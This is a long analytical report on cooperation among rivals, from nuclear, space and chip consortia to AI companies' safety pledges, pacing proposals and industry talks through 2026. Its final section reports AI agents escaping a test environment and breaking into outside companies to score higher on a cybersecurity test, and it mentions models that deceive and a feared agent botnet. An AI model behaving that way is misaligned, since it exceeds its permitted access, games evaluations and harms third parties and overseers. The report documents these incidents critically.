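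In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard, 1980). Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how well officials had understood what Khan was doing. The radio programme Argos (2004) quoted a secret report from July 1979, which concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges and might have seen drawings of the newest model. The version sent to the Dutch parliament left that model out, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch nuclear history site. A detection lag can therefore include the time a partner spends deciding whether to admit an embarrassing failure.

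The partnership gave Khan access to German designs as well as Dutch ones, which he might have stolen even from a purely Dutch programme. Inspectors in Libya later found centrifuge equipment based on designs from both Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported. Iran's enrichment programme also used Urenco's designs.

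In 1979 Urenco's joint committee tightened monitoring and asked the three countries' security services for regular reports. France and the United States later obtained Urenco centrifuges for their own plants on "black box" terms, which let them use the machines without learning how to make them. Urenco has lasted more than fifty years as a business and a bargain among allies, but within its first five years it had failed to keep a dangerous technology from spreading.

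### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. None of them could easily afford the particle accelerators that American physicists were building. The founding convention made contributions proportional to national income and capped each state's share at 25 percent of the budget. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it contributes.

CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Members therefore have no secret results to steal, and a state that leaves can still read the papers, though its physicists lose their place on the experiments. CERN can be this open partly because of the subject its founders chose. They considered including nuclear reactors but left them out because of their commercial and military value.

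Five of the same countries, with Luxembourg, also set up Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. But its members preferred to support their own reactor industries, and by the late 1960s they could no longer agree on a multi-year joint research programme. The two organisations began in the same decade with overlapping members and similar enthusiasm. The most obvious difference between them is that Euratom worked on a technology that could make money.

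CERN pooled the efforts of countries that were too small to compete alone, but it didn't end competition with the United States. That competition ended mainly because Congress cancelled a larger American accelerator in 1993. The United States then helped pay for CERN's accelerator. Political conflict can still limit participation, as it did when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

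### Intelsat

Communications satellites had commercial value, and in 1964 the United States was far ahead in building and launching them. It still needed partners, because an international call by satellite needs a ground station at each end and governments controlled most foreign telephone networks. That August, eleven countries set up Intelsat, an organisation that gave them shared ownership of a global satellite system. It launched its first satellite in April 1965.

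Members' votes were proportional to their investment. Comsat, the American company that represented the United States and managed the system, began with 61 percent. An important decision needed the votes of the largest investor plus at least another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 percent at the start. Comsat could therefore veto any important decision, but it needed some support from other members to pass one. As new members joined, the existing members' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could take no more than 17 percent. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than 0.83 × 61, or 50.6 percent, which let it keep its veto.

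The partners accepted this because the first agreement was temporary. The permanent one they negotiated took effect in 1973. Each country now invested according to its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board. Important decisions usually needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 percent could still block them unless all but three of the board's governors agreed. An international staff gradually took over from Comsat as manager.

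American influence was harder to reduce outside Intelsat. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, only if the two countries didn't use it commercially. This strengthened European support for an independent rocket, Ariane. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 formed a separate system, Intersputnik, with its allies. Rival countries shared Intelsat's network but still competed to build and launch the satellites. Intelsat grew to more than 100 member countries before their governments privatised it in 2001.

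The United States gave up formal control after nine years, but only after it had built the system, its industry had won most of the contracts, and traffic from other countries had grown. A leader in AI might also agree to give up control later if it were confident of earning a good return first. It would be less willing if it expected whoever held control in the early years to keep it permanently.

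### The International Space Station

The United States first planned its space station with Europe, Japan and Canada, and in 1993 it invited Russia to join. Russia had the most experience with long stays in orbit but almost no money. American officials hoped that Russian modules would save time and money, and that the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. NASA signed a $400 million contract with the Russian space agency, and Russia agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India.

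Under the 1998 International Space Station agreement among 15 governments, each partner pays for its own parts of the station and keeps legal control over them, while NASA leads the overall management. The partners mostly trade services instead of cash. They share the technical data needed to connect the parts but don't have to reveal how they make them. Russia has full use of its own modules, and NASA gets about three quarters of the shared resources on the rest of the station.

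The division of work on the International Space Station restricts the transfer of know-how and makes leaving expensive. Russia provides most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while the United States provides most of the electricity. Between 2011 and 2020, only Russian spacecraft could carry crews there. The partners kept working together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That July, the head of the Russian space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but the government later agreed to stay until 2028.

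The project did less to stop the spread of missile technology. Russian organisations kept helping Iran's missile programme in the 1990s, and in 2000 Congress responded by restricting NASA's payments to Russia. Relying on Russia also caused delays. The Russian module with the crew's living quarters arrived about two years late because the Russian government hadn't paid for it.

Russia joined the International Space Station after it had lost the Cold War and its economy had collapsed. China, a rising competitor, was not invited. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and China built its own station.

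### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, began with a proposal that Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in 1985. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, and each of the others pays about 9 percent. All seven have access to the results. The members' council has to decide the most important questions unanimously.

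About 90 percent of the members' contributions to ITER are components, not money. Each government wants its own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, so the members divided the work by the skills they wanted to gain. European and South Korean manufacturers share the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, which have to fit together within a few millimetres. Some sections didn't fit, and the French nuclear regulator halted the assembly in 2022, partly because of concerns about welding them. ITER's managers can't simply cancel a manufacturer's order and buy elsewhere, because the manufacturer is working for a member government.

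ITER originally planned to start the machine in 2016. Under a plan announced in 2024, research starts in 2034 and operation with full fusion fuel in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. Contributions in kind make every member dependent on the slowest one, but the pandemic and the difficulty of the engineering also caused delays.

ITER's members could tolerate an 18-year delay because none of them expected to sell fusion power soon. A joint AI project that was even two years late might have nothing useful to offer its members, unless developers outside the project had slowed down too. In that case, the delay could give safety research time to catch up.

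### Which cases resemble AI

| Case | What it has in common with frontier AI | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American bomb project | Possibly decisive military value, and one partner far ahead | Governments, not companies, developed the technology |
| Baruch Plan | Rivals with unequal capabilities who feared inspection | The public had just seen the danger at Hiroshima |
| NPT | The same knowledge has civilian and military uses | Reactor fuel is usually 3 to 5 percent enriched and bomb material about 90 percent, so inspectors have something to measure |
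| Urenco | Valuable designs that are easy to copy, and a long supply chain | The members were allies and weren't racing each other |
| CERN | Costs beyond the means of most single countries | No military or commercial prize |
| Intelsat | A profitable market with one dominant leader | The leader couldn't serve the market without its partners |
| International Space Station | Cooperation with a former military rival | Little reward for finishing alone |
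| ITER | Very expensive hardware and uncertain science | Little time pressure |

Members of CERN, ITER and the International Space Station had little to gain by leaving and finishing first. Governments probably chose joint projects in these fields for that reason, so the projects' survival is weak evidence about whether the same structure would keep rivals cooperating when finishing first would bring a large gain. Euratom suggests that the structure might fail in that case, even among friendly countries.

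Urenco and the Anglo-American arrangement since 1958 are better evidence that states can share a technology of great military value for decades. In both, the partners were allies who feared the Soviet Union more than each other. None of these projects brought two active rivals together to develop something that either thought could give it lasting dominance. The Baruch Plan came closest to attempting that. The United States and the Soviet Union later drafted the NPT largely together, but it restrained other countries more than it restrained them. Washington and Beijing might likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from third parties than on limits for themselves.

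Zaidi and Dafoe list further reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it is already spread throughout the economy, and its supply chain would be harder to police without disrupting industry. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. They also thought, in 2021, that the great powers knew more about each other than the great powers of 1946 did and had fewer directly opposed interests. Their judgment about opposed interests looks less secure after the invasion of Ukraine and years of export controls on chips.

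CERN's example best fits countries that are too small to compete alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent for a partnership of bridge powers, which are states other than the United States and China that could pool resources to build advanced AI. Cost is a good reason for them to join forces, as it was for Europe's physicists. But they also want economic growth and military security from the project, which CERN's founders kept out of theirs. The partnership would have to decide early whose companies could sell its models, or its members might return to supporting their national champions, as Euratom's did.

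## Joint ventures between competing companies: chips, aircraft and nuclear safety

Euratom's members struggled to cooperate because each had companies that wanted to sell reactors. Competing companies in other industries have still worked together, sometimes for decades, usually because a government paid them to or because an accident at one of them threatened the rest. Economists have also measured how cooperation affected chip companies' research.

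### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 Japanese computer makers expected IBM to launch a new range of machines within about five years. The machines would use very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which fit far more circuits onto a piece of silicon than earlier chips did. Kiyonori Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983) reports that leaders of Japan's ruling party proposed a joint laboratory to meet the threat, and that all the computer makers opposed it because they wanted subsidies they could spend as they liked. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also expected trouble, because in 1971 it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs, and even the partners within a pair had hardly cooperated.

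The companies gave in because they couldn't get the money any other way. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba formed a research association that ran from 1976 to 1980 and spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million). The government lent them about 30 billion of that without interest, to repay if the results made a profit. (The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts the public share at 60 percent, but a 2018 white paper from METI, MITI's successor, gives 29 billion yen out of 73 billion, or about 40 percent.)

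About 100 researchers moved into a wing of NEC's research centre, after the companies had argued for half a year about the location. Choosing the research topics took about a year. The companies settled on problems they all had, mainly how to draw finer lines on silicon and how to grow better crystals. The laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, thought this choice was one reason it succeeded, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The laboratory left out design techniques that were close to products. Applied work went to two other groups of laboratories, each serving only some of the companies, and these groups exchanged little information.

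Every team in the joint laboratory mixed researchers from different companies, but each company evaluated its own staff, partly so that the researchers wouldn't feel cut off from their employers. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the association, spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to overcome their suspicion of one another. They did cooperate to some extent. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, 16 percent of which named inventors from different companies. But most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories, according to the National Academies.

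By 1980 the project had built machines that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less, and Tarui claimed that Japan had caught up with IBM. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988, according to METI. The project doesn't account for all of this rise, since Japan's state telephone company was running its own chip projects at the same time and the companies invested heavily themselves. When the industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched many projects modelled on this one (Fujimura 2009, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*), but Japan's market share kept falling.

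### SEMATECH and the move to shared suppliers

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and the Pentagon was worried about depending on Japanese suppliers for military electronics. Congress reduced the antitrust risks of joint research in 1984. Three years later, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a consortium called SEMATECH.

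Irwin and Klenow (1996) describe SEMATECH's terms in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. The Defense Department matched the members' contributions, up to $100 million a year. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a percent. Many small companies said they couldn't afford to join. Foreign-owned companies weren't allowed to join. SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, and members remained free to do their own research.

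SEMATECH's members at first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to share processes that were critical to their success in the market (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998, *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*). In its second year, SEMATECH began to concentrate on the equipment that all its members bought from outside suppliers. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget.

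Better equipment helps every chipmaker that can buy it, including those that pay no dues to SEMATECH. SEMATECH initially made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members equipment it had helped develop, but dropped the rule in 1991 after suppliers and non-members protested. Two members left in 1992 and another in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips. The suppliers also competed with one another and worried about leaks, so most of the work moved to their own sites and they generally kept the intellectual property.

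In the mid-1990s chipmakers cooperated more widely, and without a subsidy. They wanted to switch to larger silicon wafers, and developing the new equipment would probably cost more than $10 billion. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that the costs outweighed the benefits of going first. This time, 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan formed one consortium, ten Japanese companies formed another, and the two agreed on technical standards in advance. In assurance game terms, the benefit of racing alone had become so small that no company needed to be paid to hold back. Few people think the benefit of being first to transformative AI is that small, but it may be for parts of the work, such as developing a new safety test that every rival can then copy.

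### What consortia did to their members' research

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH achieved. Members might have committed to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, which would raise their total research spending, or they might have stopped duplicating one another's work, which would lower it. Only the first explanation would justify a subsidy, because companies already have a reason to save money by sharing research.

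The data covered 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, with 689 annual observations. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending, as a share of sales, between SEMATECH members and non-members, controlling for each company's age, its past spending and industry-wide swings. Membership appeared to reduce the share by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. Using 1.4 points as the typical reduction, they calculated that members would have spent 12 percent of sales on research in 1991 without SEMATECH, instead of 10.6 percent. The difference is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending, and suggests that members had mainly cut duplicate research.

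The sample includes only six of the 14 members because it leaves out companies such as IBM whose main business wasn't chips. Companies also chose whether to join, and the method can't detect effects on those that didn't. *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) calls the estimated effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, because seven of the eight main estimates are more than twice their standard error. But six companies are too few for a precise figure. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

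A joint laboratory for AI safety could save its members money in the same way. As with a safety subsidy, they could spend the savings on capabilities unless the government required them to keep up their own safety spending, and SEMATECH had no similar rule.

Japan provides a much larger sample of consortia. A 1961 law gave tax advantages to research associations, and companies had formed 107 of them by May 1988 (Hane, *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan*, 1990). *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that companies in government-sponsored consortia often spent more on research as a result and got more out of it. So a consortium may speed up research as well as make it cheaper, which is a reason for caution if the research is on AI capabilities.

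Their later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), examines which consortia did best. For about 145 consortia with usable data, Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara counted members' patents in the technologies each consortium worked on, before, during and after the project. Both members and similar non-members patented more once a consortium began, so the rise in members' patents alone would exaggerate the benefit. In their strictest comparison, membership raised patenting by only about 5 percent.

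Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and had more to learn from one another. In one set of estimates, members' American patents grew about 14 percent more when their technologies overlapped by one standard deviation more than average. Their patents grew about 8 percent less when they competed in the same product markets by one standard deviation more than average, although this result weakens in stricter tests. Consortia that did basic research also did better than those whose work was closer to products. Budget size made little difference, though Branstetter and Sakakibara acknowledge that their spending data may be too poor to show an effect.

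Frontier developers fit this pattern only in part. They use similar methods, so they could learn a lot from one another, but they also sell to the same customers. On this evidence, a consortium that works on basic safety problems looks more promising than one that builds a product.

Members also seem to have withheld discoveries from their consortia. Many consortia owned the patents from their joint research. Members' patenting lead over other companies shrank as a typical consortium was ending, then grew sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies were withholding discoveries until they could patent them in their own names, although they may have needed time to build on what they had learned. When a technology looked profitable, companies often ran a parallel programme in-house as well. A joint AI project that owned its members' discoveries would give them the same reason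 to keep the best ones to themselves.

### Airbus and the extra competitor

In the late 1960s, American companies led by Boeing dominated the market for large airliners. Several European manufacturers could build good aircraft, but each sold too few to cover the cost of developing them. In 1969 the French and West German governments agreed to finance a joint airliner, the A300, and the next year manufacturers from the two countries formed Airbus Industrie. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979.

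Through launch aid, each government lent its national manufacturer much of the cost of developing a new model, and the manufacturer repaid the loan from a levy on each aircraft sold. If few sold, the government bore much of the loss. The partners divided up the aircraft, with the British making the wings and the Germans much of the fuselage, so a manufacturer that left could have built only part of an aircraft and would have had no government loan to develop the rest. Airbus sold all the aircraft under one name, so its members no longer competed with each other for airline orders.

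Airbus sold few aircraft in its first years, and a private company might well have given up, but the governments behind Airbus kept lending it money. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, and in 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. Cooperation had reduced competition within Europe but created a company as strong as Boeing.

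Airlines benefited from having a choice, but another strong competitor can also do harm where haste is dangerous. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling model. Boeing responded by updating the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. Two of the updated aircraft, called the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Flying still became far safer during the decades when the two companies competed, because regulators wouldn't certify an aircraft that failed their tests and airlines learned from each accident. The crashes therefore don't prove that the world would be safer without Airbus.

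Bridge powers that follow this example could have the same effect on the AI race. If five countries merge programmes that are each too weak to compete at the frontier, there will be four fewer programmes overall but possibly one more at the frontier. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, an additional frontier competitor makes a disaster more likely. The partnership might still be worthwhile if its members would otherwise depend on a foreign company they don't trust, or if it agreed to stay behind the frontier. However, Airbus's founders didn't want to stay behind their competitors, and taxpayers who finance a national champion seldom want that either.

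The governments restrained their subsidies for a while. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit launch aid to a third of a new aircraft's development cost. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2004) estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3 percent afterwards, which suggests that the limit weakened competition. But in 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and complained to the World Trade Organization. The two sides fought over each other's subsidies until they agreed a truce in 2021.

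### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities began to cooperate because they feared one another's accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily shut other reactors from the same maker, stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year and ordered expensive changes across the industry. Utilities also shared liability, because the Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor operator contribute to the damages from a large accident at any American plant.

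Better communication might have prevented the meltdown. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody effectively warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team watches the operators at work for roughly two weeks, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows the chief executives how their plants compare. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less to insure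 a plant with a good rating.

A simple example shows why the utilities paid for this. Suppose an accident at one badly run plant would cost each of 50 other companies $200 million. If a better inspection lowers the chance of that accident by 1 percentage point, it is worth $2 million to each company and $100 million to all of them. If the inspection costs $10 million, no company would pay for it alone, but together they gain ten times what they spend. Each would still prefer that the others pay, so an arrangement like this needs a way to keep everyone in. In INPO's case, the insurer required membership, and the NRC would have scrutinized any company that stayed out.

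*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of INPO. It argues that the accident taught utilities that they shared one reputation, and that INPO used their fear of losing it to establish common professional standards. Executives who might have resisted a government inspector found it harder to explain a poor rating to a room of their peers. But Rees also shows how much INPO relied on the NRC. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant, which stopped it from earning money. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left.

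Annual emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and utilities earn more when their reactors run without interruption. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes, because every American plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group.

Critics object most to the secrecy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for the INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only in confidence. That is plausible, but the secrecy also means that people living near a plant can't check whether its rating is deserved. Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel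 in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed the damage.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of self-regulation without an enforcer. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members reduced their pollution no faster than comparable companies outside it, and possibly more slowly.

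INPO also had an advantage that AI companies lack. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping a plant in another state, and regulators usually let them recover safety spending through electricity bills. AI companies compete for the same customers, so an accident at one might benefit its rivals, even if it also brought new rules for all of them. They would have as much reason as the utilities did to fear one another's accidents only if an accident were likely to halt the whole industry.

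### Conditions that recur

An outside threat brought the companies together in every case, but the kind of threat shaped each venture's purpose. The Japanese companies were worried about IBM, the Americans about Japan, and the Europeans about Boeing's dominance. Those ventures ended or softened some rivalries among their members so that they could compete harder with outsiders. Only INPO, whose members mainly feared an accident, existed chiefly to make its industry safer. A government that brings its AI companies together to beat China should therefore expect a faster race, even if the companies share some safety research.

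Except at Airbus, whose members gave up selling rival airliners, the companies pooled work that didn't decide who won customers. SEMATECH's members learned which work this was only by first trying to share more. AI companies could probably share accident reports, methods for testing dangerous capabilities and defences against theft, through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023. It is less clear whether they could share research on making models follow instructions reliably, because customers pay for that too.

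Public money helped when it came with terms the companies would otherwise have refused. Japan's government insisted on a joint laboratory, and the French and German governments paid only for a joint aircraft. The sums didn't have to be large compared with the companies' revenue. METI estimates that subsidies to the VLSI participants in that period came to at most 0.5 percent of their sales. But frontier developers can raise far more from investors than SEMATECH received from the Pentagon, so a similar grant might not persuade them to accept unwelcome terms. Government contracts, access to classified information about threats, or legal protection for the joint work might be more persuasive.

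An outside enforcer mattered most where members could profit by letting the others do the work. Members of SEMATECH, the chip consortium, could leave on two years' notice, and three did. A utility that left INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, would have had to answer to its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Governments could give an AI safety institute similar backing at home by making good ratings a condition of insurance or public contracts, but a foreign company that depended on neither could ignore the institute.

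## What AI companies and governments have agreed up to December 2026

By December 2026, leading AI companies had promised to share some safety information, test their models and hire outside auditors, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk. These are agreements on safety practice, which cover the work a developer does. No company or government had publicly made a pacing agreement, in which rivals agree to limit the speed of AI development. A few companies had individually promised to stop under certain conditions, and one of them withdrew its promise.

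### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, 15 American companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting weights. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the scores may understate what companies did, though rivals had little other evidence for deciding whether to trust one another.

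Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 (Axios, *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or attack the models, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The Forum also lacks the outside pressure that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) effective, because no insurer or regulator penalizes a company for leaving.

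In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is the closest AI companies have come to a shared promise to stop. But each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has reached it, so a company under pressure can raise the limit without breaking its promise.

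### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had already made a similar promise on its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

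This is the clearest case so far of competition undoing a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. Anthropic announced the change openly and no rival had promised anything in return, so it wasn't defection. Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, because in the model restraint by one company achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all companies would. But a quarter of a large reduction in risk would still be worth a lot to the public, even if the disadvantage to Anthropic was more than it was willing to accept.

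The new rule would also do little if everyone adopted it, because only a company with a clear lead would have to pause, and no company has a clear lead in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are more dangerous than races with a clear leader.

### The pauses and the employees' letter of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment. They had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower pause, with a two-week halt to one kind of training, which prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic,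 whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Each company decided what to stop and when to resume, and neither made its pause conditional on a rival's actions. These pauses, like OpenAI's later one in September, followed security failures, so they are weak evidence that companies are willing to cooperate. The companies also lost only a few weeks, much less than the extra year or two that advocates of pacing want.

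That same July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta addressed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a slowdown, to the US government. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". An employee petition doesn't bind a company, even if the company endorses it. But companies compete hard for researchers, so staff who care about safety have influence out of proportion to their numbers.

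Anthropic's leaders had made a similar argument in June, when the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Four months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause even if others did not. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would pause as long as others did, but calling for a global rule does not prove that it would.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

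Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could put the extra time to use. He doesn't want to stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
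2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one that has led to action, and unlike the other two, it wouldn't affect the speed of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but they didn't all support the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would reduce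 misuse, but much of the race would continue because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Altman's quick response gives some support to what Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how this works in hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. A company seems less likely to give up months of progress to attract recruits.

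Some critics objected to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race invites the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, warned that letting a few large American companies write the rules would entrench them, according to Arab48's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحثون آلية مشتركة لمراقبة المخاطر* (2026). Both objections apply more strongly to a private deal on speed than to embedded evaluators, who impose a burden on Anthropic even if no rival follows its example.

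Neither the United States nor China took up the idea. Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax", according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. A newspaper editorial isn't a government's negotiating position, but Beijing has a plausible reason to be suspicious. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so China would have to slow down while remaining short of chips. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives the laggard technology in exchange for its restraint. Amodei's plan offers Beijing little beyond a lower risk of disaster, which would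 be enough only if Beijing shared his view of the danger.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access that employees have, because even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the most concrete promise of the autumn became weaker within two months, though no one openly broke it.

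Amodei also moved further towards regulation. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block unsafe releases. In his November essay, he also called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country.

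### Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's September essay. Days after the essay appeared, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the companies had been talking about safety for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the talks seemed to concern safety work more than any agreement to slow down or stop development. Lehane said the companies did not need an antitrust waiver.

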